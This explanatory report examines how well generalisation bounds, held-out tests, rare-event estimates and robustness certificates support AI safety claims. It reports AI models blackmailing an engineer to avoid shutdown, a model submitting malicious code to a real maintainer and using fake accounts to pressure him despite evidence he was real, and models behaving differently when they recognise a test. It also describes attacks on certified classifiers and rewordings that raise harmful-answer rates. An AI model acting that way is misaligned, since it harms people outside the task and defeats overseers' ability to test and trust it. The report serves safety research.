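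Zhang and Louis also tested whether measures stay stable under small changes to training that barely affect test error. On a dataset of clothing pictures, changing the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights) lowered a ResNet-50 network's path norm from about 100,000 to about 0.1. Reducing the learning rate tenfold then brought it back to 100,000 or more. One PAC-Bayes measure was much steadier, but it gave nearly the same values for handwritten digits, clothing and colour photographs, even though the networks' test error was much higher on the photographs.

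Zhang and Louis found a bound that tracked the difficulty of the data, based on the probability that a network with random weights would fit the training set. Because the training method doesn't affect this probability, the bound can't show whether one method is better than another. It also applies only to a randomised classifier. Defenders of the other measures could reply that the optimiser affects which network training finds, so a good measure should respond to it. Zhang and Louis agree when the optimiser changes the network's predictions, but they object to measures that change greatly when the predictions and test error hardly change.

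Ebtekar and colleagues raise the more basic problem that a bound doesn't justify the preference it relies on. In their example, a learner has to guess a function on the whole numbers from 0 to 18, with arithmetic that wraps around at 19. The learner knows that 4 maps to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. The function $x$ fits these examples and predicts that 0 maps to 0. The function $x^3 - 4x^2 - 6x + 9$ also fits them, but predicts that 0 maps to 9. Each belongs to a family of 361 functions, so a union bound gives both families the same penalty. The theory gives a reason to choose a small family, which is to avoid overfitting, but doesn't show which small family will contain a good answer.

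They solve this by preferring rules that are short to describe given all the information the learner already has. They prove that another predictor can do better only to the extent that its code already contains information about the data. This ideal learner is not computable, so the theory doesn't produce a number for a real network. They say it "remains unclear after much investigation" whether explanations based on existing bounds apply to practical neural networks.

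The compression bounds seem to partly explain why a trained network generalizes. If training has found a short description that fits a very large number of examples, that description will probably fit new examples from the same source. The bounds don't explain why training finds such descriptions or why real data has them. They also only partly explain why the original network generalizes if nobody has compressed it without making it perform worse.

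### What this means for a safety argument

A bound can be valid even if its formula ranks models poorly. If the clinics have a correct proof that their model's error is at most 15%, that limit holds even if the same formula would rank other models badly. But a developer shouldn't cite a drop in the bound from 20% to 15% as evidence that a new version is better, because the new version could have a higher true error.

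A bound also covers only the model and conditions used to calculate it. The method from Bazinet and colleagues compares a network with a simpler surrogate, and its bound doesn't include the original network's complexity. The clinics could get a good bound this way without knowing why their model works. If they then opened a branch in a town with very different patients, they would have no grounds for applying the bound there.

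An explanation could support a claim about the new branch. Suppose the clinics find that their model sorts messages by the symptoms patients describe, and that changing the patient's name, the spelling or the address doesn't affect the sorting. They would then have a reason to expect the model to work wherever patients describe their symptoms similarly. The explanation might be wrong, but staff can test it by changing one thing at a time, as Dziugaite and colleagues did with their networks, and the safety case can report the worst result as well as the average.

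Most explanations in this debate are narrower than that. The large comparisons varied training settings, such as network depth and the amount of data. A measure that passed those tests could support a claim that retraining the clinics' model on more messages won't make it worse, but not a claim about how the model will perform during flu season, because the bounds assume that new messages come from the same source as the training messages.

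Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal object that a simple test-based bound, though tighter, gives "no structural insight". They argue that a language model generalises because its internal activity uses a limited set of features. When they gave their models inputs very unlike ordinary text, such as random noise, the number of active features rose sharply, and they propose using this rise as a warning signal for unfamiliar inputs. Messages about flu are much closer to the clinics' usual post than random noise is, so staff would have to check whether the signal responds to them.

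## Is a generalisation bound better evidence than a held-out test?

A held-out test is usually better evidence than a generalisation bound, because it gives a much tighter limit on a model's error from far fewer examples and works for any model. A bound calculated from the training data helps mainly when developers have no examples to spare for testing or have reused their test set too often. Neither method can show that a failure is as rare as a claim about catastrophic risk requires. Researchers have developed ways to estimate rare failures, but the estimates come without a guarantee.

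### The same examples, used two ways

Suppose the clinics have 10,000 labelled messages. If they keep these out of training and test the finished model on them, Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the true error can exceed the measured error. At 95% confidence, the margin is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{2 \times 10{,}000}} \approx 0.012,$$

or 1.2 percentage points. If they train on the messages instead, and the resulting update to the model takes up 1,000 bits, the compression bound gives a margin of

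$$\sqrt{\frac{1{,}000 \ln 2 + \ln 20}{2 \times 10{,}000}} \approx 0.19.$$

The term for the 1,000 bits is 693, while the term for confidence is 3. To restore a margin of 1.2 points, the clinics would need 232 times as many training messages, or about 2.3 million. The held-out test has no term for bits because the clinics finalise the model before they look at the test messages, so only one model could score well by chance.

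Zhu and colleagues point this out in their own paper on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. One of their theorems covers developers who have labelled prompts from a new source. The compression charge "drops out", they write, as long as the choice of model didn't depend on those prompts. The theorem allows any source, including the one that supplied the training prompts, so it can show how large a held-out test would have to be to match their main results. These figures assume 64 answers per prompt, as in their experiments:

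| Task | Training prompts behind the compression bound | Penalty | Held-out prompts for the same penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 10.9 points | about 200 |
| Programming | 504,885 | 7.7 points | about 390 |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 8.3 points | about 340 |
| Database queries | 2,544,390 | 6.0 points | about 650 |

If they had held out the 4,096 prompts on which they measured accuracy, less than 1% of the training data, the penalty would have been about 2.4 points. The same test would have worked for the larger teacher model, which has no useful compression bound. Their result is interesting as a theory of what this kind of training learns, but as evidence of a model's accuracy it is equivalent to a test with a few hundred questions.

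### Scarce data and overused tests

When there are very few examples, holding some out for testing leaves even fewer for training. Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues (2021) compared PAC-Bayes bounds with held-out test bounds in *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?*, using artificial classification problems with 30 to 60 examples. To find out how tight each bound could be in principle, they tuned a separate learning algorithm for each one on 80,000 similar problems. Few developers with 30 examples would have that many similar problems to tune on.

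The PAC-Bayes bounds, which let the model learn from every example, were slightly tighter than test-set bounds calculated with Chernoff's inequality, a common simplification. The exact binomial calculation for a test set gave the tightest bounds of all. With so few examples, the difference matters. If a model makes one mistake on 18 test examples, the exact calculation limits its error to 20% at 90% confidence, while Chernoff's inequality gives 24%. Foong and colleagues also proved that the usual PAC-Bayes proof can't reproduce the exact calculation, even when the model's complexity penalty is zero.

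Training on 40% of the examples and testing on the other 60% gave the best guarantees, but the resulting model had about twice the true error of the corresponding PAC-Bayes model. With so little data, a developer may have to accept a less accurate model to get a better guarantee.

Test sets can also become less reliable with reuse. Suppose the clinics' supplier tests a version of the model on the 10,000 messages, uses the score to adjust the model and tests it again on the same messages. The number of mistakes can take 10,001 values, so each score can reveal about 13 bits of information about the test set. After 75 rounds the supplier could have used nearly 1,000 bits, and a proof that allows for the worst case gives a margin of 19 points, the same as the compression bound. Few suppliers would exploit the scores so thoroughly, but the simple 1.2-point margin no longer applies.

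If the clinics told the supplier only whether each version had passed, the worst-case margin after 75 rounds would be about 5 points. A fresh set of 10,000 messages would return it to 1.2 points. Without fresh messages, a compression bound from the training data is a reasonable fallback, because its penalty depends on the size of the final update and not on the number of earlier versions.

### The rule of three

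The clinics' clean run on 30,000 messages supported a limit of 0.01%, and the same reasoning works for any number of trials. A model that fails with probability $p$ gets through $n$ independent trials without a failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ that makes this 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

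The approximation works because $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three.

To show that the misfiling rate is at most one in a million, the clinics would need 3 million trials without an error, which is three years of messages. If two doctors each spent a minute deciding the right queue for every message, labelling would take 100,000 hours. To have a 90% chance of passing, the model would also need a true misfiling rate of about one in 28 million, much lower than the rate claimed.

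A compression bound has a zero-error version too. For a 1,000-bit update, the allowed probability of a lucky clean run is $0.05 \times 2^{-1{,}000}$ instead of 0.05, and the limit becomes

$$p \approx \frac{1{,}000 \ln 2 + \ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{696}{n}.$$

A limit of one in a million would therefore take about 700 million independent training messages, and the model would have to sort every one correctly.

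Neither figure is close to what the strictest claims require. Limiting the failure rate to one in a billion per request would take 3 billion failure-free trials with a held-out test, or 700 billion training examples with a generalisation bound.

### Why testing can't establish very high reliability

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli argued that statistical testing could not support the reliability figures set for aircraft. The usual target is at most one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this would take 3 billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years for one copy of the system or 340 years for a thousand copies.

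Butler and Finelli also considered a popular way around the problem, in which separate teams write several versions of the software and the versions vote. If the clinics used two models that each misfile one message in 1,000, and the errors were independent, both would misfile about one message in a million. But the same messages can be hard for both models. To check that joint errors are that rare, the clinics would need about 3 million trials, as many as they would need without the independence argument.

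Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, using Bayesian reasoning. They showed that someone who starts with no idea of a system's failure rate and then sees it run without failure for some time should give it only about a 50% chance of lasting as long again. In terms of trials, if every failure rate from 0 to 1 is equally plausible at the start, then after $n$ clean trials the probability that the next $m$ are also clean is

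$$\frac{n+1}{n+m+1}.$$

After 3 million clean tests, the clinics would have a 75% chance of a year with no misfiled messages. For a 99.9% chance, they would need about a billion clean tests.

Time is less of an obstacle for language models, because developers can run many copies at once and don't have to wait for real flights. Judging the results is harder. If an automatic judge raises a false alarm on one reply in 10,000, a run of 3 million tests will produce about 300 false alarms for people to check. If the judge misses some kind of failure altogether, a clean run provides no evidence about that kind of failure.

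### Combining tests with earlier evidence

Littlewood and Strigini's calculation also implies that an assessor with good reasons to expect high reliability needs fewer tests. But a Bayesian calculation normally requires a probability for every possible failure rate, and nobody can defend so much detail. In conservative Bayesian inference, which underlies Bishop and colleagues' calculation for systems with a clean record, the assessor states one or two beliefs and assumes the worst about everything else.

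Suppose an assessor is 90% confident, before any testing, that the clinics' model misfiles at most one message in ten million. The claim to establish is a rate of at most one in a million. The worst case consistent with the assessor's belief is that a good model has a rate of exactly one in ten million and a bad one has a rate just above one in a million, where tests have the most trouble catching it. After $n$ clean tests, confidence in the claim is at least

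$$\frac{0.9\,(1-10^{-7})^n}{0.9\,(1-10^{-7})^n + 0.1\,(1-10^{-6})^n}.$$

This reaches 95% after about 830,000 tests, compared with 3 million under the rule of three. The saving depends entirely on the assessor's initial confidence:

| Initial confidence in one in ten million | Clean tests needed for 95% confidence in one in a million |
|---|---|
| 90% | 830,000 |
| 50% | 3.3 million |
| 10% | 5.7 million |

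When initial confidence is 50% or less, the Bayesian method requires more tests than the rule of three. Its confidence figure is the probability that this model is good, whereas confidence under the rule of three limits how often a bad model would pass.

A loose generalisation bound can't supply the initial confidence. With 10,000 training messages, no training errors and a 1,000-bit update, the compression bound limits the error rate to about 7%. About 43 held-out tests with no errors would give the same limit, so the bound rules out only models that would probably fail one of the first few dozen tests anyway. The confidence would have to come from something else, such as years of using a similar model, together with an argument that the experience applies to the new model.

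### Estimating rare failures

Estimating the rate of a rare event can take far fewer trials than setting a limit on it. The main technique is importance sampling, which makes the event common and then corrects for the change. Suppose a model gives a dangerous reply once in 10,000 attempts, and developers build an altered version that gives each dangerous reply 1,000 times as often. In 500 attempts, the altered version produces about 50 dangerous replies. Each counts as a thousandth of a reply, so the estimate is 0.05 in 500, or one in 10,000. Ordinary sampling would probably find none in 500 attempts.

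In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested how accurate such estimates are. They used language models with one, two and four layers, which were small enough to run on about 4.3 billion random inputs for each of eight kinds of text. This gave them reliable figures for how often the models produced particular tokens. They then tried to estimate probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion using only 65,536 runs of the model.

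Two of Wu and Hilton's methods used importance sampling to search for inputs that trigger the rare token. Another recorded the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs, split each record into two parts, and recombined parts from different inputs to create billions of artificial records. This assumes the two parts are independent. The searches were more accurate than the recombination method, and both approaches beat random sampling. Wu and Hilton remain interested in methods that don't search, because a trigger can be practically impossible to find even when its probability is easy to work out.

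The study's scores somewhat overstate how well the methods work. Many of the raw estimates were zero, which the scoring formula can't handle, so the researchers adjusted each method's output using the true probabilities, which a developer wouldn't know. The study also covered only single tokens, whereas a harmful reply or action usually takes many.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) removed the adjustment and tested the methods on the same models. The searches often found no trigger for the rarest tokens and estimated their probability as zero. The recombination method overestimated, especially for the rarest tokens. The paper's own method splits a rare event into stages, so a one-in-a-million event might become six steps that each have a one-in-ten chance. It was less biased, but its errors varied more from token to token. The older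 recombination method did better on a score that penalised underestimates heavily, because it tended to overestimate. Underestimates are also worse than overestimates in a safety case, where the most serious mistake would be to estimate the probability of a real danger as zero.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimate how often a model gives a harmful answer to a particular question. They put 313 harmful requests to five models with safety training. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most likely answer, it complied with 1.6% of the requests. It complied at least once with 74% of them when it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each.

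To avoid drawing so many samples, Angell and colleagues made an unsafe version of each model by shifting its internal activity away from refusal, then used importance sampling. Their estimates generally matched brute-force estimates while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. But some of their estimates were below one in a billion, and brute force with 10,000 samples can't check an estimate far below one in 10,000. The method can also miss harms that the unsafe version rarely produces. If half of a model's harmful answers were like this, the estimate from a typical run would be about half the true rate. They add that the judge may be wrong, and that they tested only single exchanges with models that don't reason before answering.

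### Forecasting from small tests to large deployments

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict how a model will behave when it receives many more requests than its developers tested. For each test request, they measured the probability of a bad response, even if none had occurred. They then fitted a straight line to the ten highest probabilities, on a suitable logarithmic scale, and extended it to estimate the highest probability in a larger set of requests.

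One test of the method used requests for instructions to make one of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The method used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the probability that the worst request among 10,000 to 90,000 would elicit the instructions. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests.

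In most of these tests, the bad response was one specific sentence, because its probability takes little compute to calculate. Angell and colleagues later estimated the probability of harmful answers in general instead, and used 30% of a set of reworded requests to forecast the worst cases in the rest. Jones and colleagues assume that future requests come from the same source as the tested ones, and didn't study what happens when users change their behaviour.

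These forecasts are good reasons to investigate a model further. If the clinics forecast that one of next year's million requests will probably get a dangerous reply, they should fix the model before using it. A low forecast is weaker evidence that a model is safe, because a method that underestimates a third of the time can easily give a dangerous model a low forecast.

### One attempt or many

A model's measured failure rate also depends on how the test requests are worded. Angell and colleagues had another model reword harmful requests without trying to defeat the safeguards. The estimated probability that Phi-4 would give a harmful answer to one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes was about one in a million, but it was 19% for a rewording with the same meaning. A held-out test that includes only the original wording would make the model look far safer than it is.

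Ordinary questions show a milder version of this. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right on every repeated try and on close variants of the same question, the average fell to 86%. A high average can therefore hide many questions on which a model is only usually right. These figures don't measure the models' general reliability, because the questions were developed from ones that some model had already got wrong.

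The clinics need the single-try figure, because their model sorts each message once. If they claim that the model recognises chest pain however a patient describes it, they need the consistent figure, and their sample size is the number of separate cases they test, not the number of wordings.

A single success with a dangerous ability can be enough to cause harm. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of software vulnerabilities. When other researchers gave the same model better tools, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts. The 5% was a sound measurement of the model with its original tools, but not an upper limit on what it could do. A larger held-out set would only have made that measurement more precise, and a generalisation bound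 based on the same kind of test would also have applied only to the model with its original tools.

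## How have guarantees failed to predict what running systems did?

Guarantees have failed to predict the behavior of running systems for four main reasons: the inputs changed, the theorem covered the wrong property, the code differed from the mathematics, or the bound was much more pessimistic than the system's actual behavior. The theorems themselves were usually correct. Checking their premises would have caught most of the coding mistakes, but not the cases where every premise was true and the theorem didn't cover the danger.

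### When the inputs change

A generalisation bound covers new inputs only if they come from the same source as the old ones. For a new source, learning theory offers the domain adaptation bound, which adds a penalty for the change. Shai Ben-David and colleagues gave the best-known version in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains* (2010). If $R_{\text{old}}(h)$ and $R_{\text{new}}(h)$ are a model's error rates on the two sources, then

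$$R_{\text{new}}(h) \le R_{\text{old}}(h) + \Delta + \lambda.$$

Any two models that the architecture can represent disagree on some fraction of old inputs and some fraction of new ones. $\Delta$ is the largest difference between those two fractions for any pair. $\lambda$ is the lowest sum of error on old inputs and error on new inputs that any one of these models can achieve.

The proof compares $h$ with $h^*$, the model that achieves this lowest total. $h$ is wrong on a new input only if $h^*$ is wrong or the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement is at most $\Delta$ higher on new inputs than on old ones, and they disagree on an old input only if at least one of them is wrong. So the error rate of $h$ on new inputs is at most $R_{\text{old}}(h) + \Delta + \lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the sum of $h^*$'s error rates on old and new inputs.

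Suppose the clinics tested their model on summer messages and want an upper limit on its error in flu season. The only term they can easily measure is the summer error. To estimate $\Delta$, they would need winter messages in advance and would have to consider every pair of models the architecture allows. A single simple pair can make the bound too loose to be useful. Suppose one model marks every message as routine, and the other marks messages that mention a cough as urgent and the rest as routine. The two disagree only on messages that mention a cough. If those make up 5% of messages in summer and 45% in winter, $\Delta$ is at least 40 percentage points, even if the clinics' own model handles coughs perfectly.

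$\lambda$ is even harder to estimate, because it depends on the right answers for winter messages. During an epidemic, the doctors might start calling fever with aches routine, although they called it urgent in summer. No single model could then be right in both seasons, and the clinics couldn't discover this from unlabelled messages. If they had enough labelled winter messages to estimate $\lambda$, they could test the model on those messages directly and wouldn't need the theorem.

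### Training on cases like the test

Safety training can also fail when the situation changes. AI models from several companies had behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to fix this in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. They generated tens of thousands of similar dilemmas and trained the model on transcripts of an assistant responding to them without misbehaving. The table gives the average rate of misbehaviour on three tests, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

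| Extra training data | Size | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, assistant resists | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, assistant also reasons about its values | 29 million tokens | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The models trained on similar dilemmas did well on the three tests but did not improve on a separate automated audit that covered a wider range of situations. The model trained on advice did best on the audit's overall measure of misbehaviour. Kutasov and colleagues think training on near-copies of a test is risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much less common in general.

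Something similar happened with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model. It was trained on the artificial dilemmas and had a blackmail rate near zero. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on the dilemmas.

The domain adaptation bound would have been a poor guide to these results. The artificial dilemmas closely resemble the tests, whereas in the advice conversations the user has the dilemma and the model only gives advice. The penalty $\Delta$ should therefore be larger for the advice data, yet it worked as well as 28 times as many tokens of dilemmas. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that advice works because it teaches the reasons for good behaviour, and the bound doesn't measure whether data does this.

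Seemingly minor details of the inputs also affected behavior. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the story was not named Claude. Nearly all the safety training for its generation of models used conversations without tools, which had been enough for chatbots but not for models acting on their own. Adding descriptions of tools to the training conversations helped, even though the model never needed the tools.

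A bound calculated from the fine-tuning data can't account for what the model learned earlier. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on different documents about how the models should behave, then gave them identical alignment training, and the models could still end up with different values. Jack Lindsey, writing in December 2026 about the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team, said that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

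### Models that recognise a test

A held-out test assumes that test inputs and real inputs come from the same source. If a model can tell them apart and behaves differently on test inputs, that assumption is false, no matter how many examples the test contains.

An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026 shows how much this can matter. AISI was testing models' hacking skills by asking them to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, and the models had access to the real internet. In 10 of 122 runs, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, a model took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that its model Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts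 to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted.

Mythos 5 had called the people it was attacking "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated whether this belief explained the attack. They replayed the incident with simulated tools and edited the summary of earlier work that the model resumed from, inserting up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test.

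With about four of these additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Even with all 16, it continued the attack in each of 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section that read "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in three of 25 runs.

A developer could therefore calculate a valid bound from the model's nearly perfect score on questions about harm, while the same model attacked people in the situation those questions described. Most of the other models in the experiment showed a similar gap between answers and actions, though its size depended on the wording. When the question was only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear only for Mythos 5 and two other Anthropic models.

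Mythos 5 often gave poor reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. It pointed to a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such files. In some answers it cited dates in 2026 as a sign that the environment was artificial, although that was the correct year. The errors always favoured continuing the task, which Järviniemi and colleagues interpret as motivated reasoning.

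They also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges, several times each, and counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the exercise:

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping, when it stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | harmful or out of scope |
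| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | harmful or out of scope |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | harmful or out of scope |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | practical obstacles |

Neither Opus 5.5 nor GPT-5.5 attacked in any run. If the runs were independent, the rule of three would limit the attack rate to 1% for Opus 5.5 and 0.6% for GPT-5.5, but the runs reused the same 100 scenarios, so the real limits are weaker. GPT-5.5's result is also less reassuring than Opus 5.5's. It mostly stopped because it expected an attack to be impractical, so it might behave differently where attacking is easier. The 8% rate for Opus 4.8 may be too low, since 153 of its 200 runs ended early when the model ran out of room for more text.

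Opus 5.5 has a different problem. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, while the newer Anthropic models suspected it much more often. Suppose a model never attacks when it recognises a test, attacks with probability $q$ when it thinks the situation is real, and recognises a share $a$ of the tests. Its measured attack rate is then

$$(1-a)\,q.$$

If $q$ is 10% and the model recognises 99% of tests, developers will measure an attack rate of 0.1%, a hundredth of $q$. The same correction applies when a model shows no attacks in 300 tests. If it recognised 90% of them, only 30 were informative, and the rule of three gives an upper limit on $q$ of about 10% instead of 1%.

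Nobody knows the right value of $a$ for Opus 5.5. A model may recognise a test without writing that it has, and suspecting a test doesn't necessarily change what it does. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that they can't confidently attribute the lower attack rates of newer Anthropic models to better alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether improved training or awareness of testing explains the decline.

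The domain adaptation bound can't make the argument work. If one model never attacks, and another recognises every test and attacks whenever it isn't in one, the two behave identically in testing and differently every time in real use. $\Delta$ is then 100 percentage points, so the bound is vacuous.

Tests can also overstate how often a model would behave badly in real use. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated. It might have been more careful with real tools, so its 32% attack rate could be too high. But a model can also mistake the real world for a simulation, as Mythos 5 did. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure that 0.76% of its internal traffic, which was real use, showed signs that the model thought it was in a simulation. They recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model says that nothing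 is real.

Sometimes the people running a test get the premise wrong. Anthropic describes four earlier incidents in which Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but was connected to the open internet because of a configuration mistake.

Developers can partly check the same-source premise by asking models to separate test transcripts from real ones, as AISI did in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026). If a model cannot tell them apart, that gives some reassurance, but the model or its successor may succeed in a different test.

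### Certificates for the wrong property

Robustness certificates for image classifiers show how a guarantee can hold while the system fails. An attacker can often make a classifier mislabel a photograph by changing its pixels so slightly that people don't notice. A certificate is a proof that every image within a stated distance of the submitted image would get the same label.

Randomised smoothing is a common way to produce certificates:

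1. The program makes many copies of the image and adds random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each.
2. A neural network labels every copy, and the most common label wins.
3. The program calculates a distance, called the certified radius, from the share of copies that received the winning label.

The usual formula for the radius is $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$, where $p$ is a cautious estimate of the winning share and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts it into a number of standard deviations. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.99$, the radius is about 1.16. The distance between two images is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their pixel values.

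The certificate covers only small changes to an image. A photograph in the CIFAR-10 dataset contains 3,072 pixel values, and the average certified radius for these photographs at $\sigma = 0.5$ is 0.47. A change of that distance, spread evenly, would alter each value by about two of its 255 brightness steps. Slightly darkening the whole picture can easily exceed that distance, although a person would still see the same object.

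*Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) exploited this. Its Shadow Attack looks for a large but natural-looking change, like a soft shadow across the picture, by penalising abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels and shifts in the colour balance. It also pushes the altered image so far into the region of a wrong label that the noisy copies get the wrong label too. The program then issues a certificate for that label. The certificate is true because all nearby images get the same label, even though that label is wrong.

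The table compares the average certified radius of ordinary photographs with that of attack images.

| Dataset | Noise $\sigma$ | Ordinary photographs | Attack images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

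On CIFAR-10, the attack images got stronger certificates than the real photographs at every noise level. On ImageNet, the two got about equally strong certificates at the lowest noise level, and the attack images got weaker ones at the others. Ghiasi and colleagues tried only ten of the possible wrong labels on ImageNet to save computing time, so a fuller search might have found attack images with stronger certificates.

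They then attacked CROWN-IBP, a method that calculates how far a small change to an image can spread through each layer of a network. For nine small networks certified against changes of two brightness steps per pixel, ordinary photographs received a certificate for the right label 42% of the time, while attack images received one for a wrong label 46% of the time. A user who knows an attacker may be present therefore learns very little from a certificate.

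A certificate can help an attacker. It gives a distance within which no attack can succeed, so the attacker can start searching beyond it. An attack in *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) that does this found the smallest successful change 74% more often than comparable attacks, and its median change was over 10% smaller.

Defenders of certificates can fairly reply that certificates were never meant to guarantee a correct label. A certificate does rule out a whole class of attacks, including ones nobody has invented, which testing cannot do. Ghiasi and colleagues accept this and call the certificates mathematically rigorous, but they warn against treating one as a sign that a label is right. Later methods also certify against rotations and changes in brightness, but each still covers only the changes it specifies. The clinics would have the same difficulty with a proof that their model's answer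 never changes when a patient mistypes two letters, because it would not cover unexpected wording, such as a patient with chest pain who might write that an elephant is sitting on them.

### Code that departs from the proof

Even a theorem about the right property can fail to predict a program's behavior if the program doesn't do what the theorem assumes. CPO's approximations, which led it to exceed its safety limits in Safety Gym, were deliberate, but other departures from a theorem's assumptions are accidental, and some are very small.

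Rounding is one source of error. Proofs about neural networks usually use real numbers, while computers keep only a limited number of digits. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216. A verifier, a program that proves facts about a network, can make rounding errors in its calculations, and the network can make different ones when it runs.

*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) showed that attackers can systematically exploit floating-point errors. Jia and Rinard took a trained network that a complete verifier had declared robust, and searched efficiently for inputs that disproved the claim. A complete verifier should settle every question correctly. They also designed networks that made an incomplete verifier give wrong results, although this type should leave a question open when it can't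 prove the answer.

*Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) describes an attack on even simpler models, linear classifiers, which answer according to the sign of a weighted sum plus a constant. The distance from an input $x$ to the nearest input with a different answer is exactly

$$\frac{|w \cdot x + b|}{\lVert w \rVert},$$

where $w$ is the list of weights, $\lVert w \rVert$ is its length and $b$ is the constant. No approximation is involved until a computer evaluates the formula. Rounding can then make the result slightly too large, which leaves a thin layer of inputs inside the certified radius that get a different answer. The attack searches for them. It also worked against a neural network whose verifier had reported a deliberately cautious radius.

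The attack might itself depend on rounding, if the computer underestimates the size of the attacker's change. The paper therefore also tests a stricter version, in which the true size of the change must be within the radius. This version succeeds less often but still sometimes, although under the theorem it should never succeed.

The proposed repair is to calculate with intervals. At each step, the program rounds one copy of the result down and another up, so that the true value always lies between them. It then reports the lower end as the certified radius. The certificates become slightly weaker, but they hold for the running program as well as in exact arithmetic. Jia and Rinard likewise say that verifiers must model rounding either accurately or conservatively. Rounding errors matter less in practice than the Shadow Attack, because they only affect inputs very close to the edge of the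 certified region.

Larger errors come from ordinary programming mistakes. Differential privacy guarantees that a trained model reveals little about any one person in its training data. In its simplest form, the guarantee is that if two datasets differ by one person's record, no outcome of training is more than $e^{\varepsilon}$ times as likely with one as with the other. Quantilizers rely on a similar ratio limit. Developers usually achieve differential privacy by capping each record's influence on training and adding random noise.

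Florian Tramèr and colleagues checked one such program, with a published limit of $\varepsilon = 0.21$, in *Debugging Differential Privacy* (2022). They trained thousands of small image classifiers, some with a particular record and some without it, then tried to tell the two groups apart. If a test wrongly flags 1% of the models trained without the record, a limit of 0.21 allows it to correctly flag at most about 1.2% of the models trained with it. Their test did far better, and they concluded with overwhelming confidence that the true $\varepsilon$ was above 2.79, a value that would raise the 1.2% limit to about 16%.

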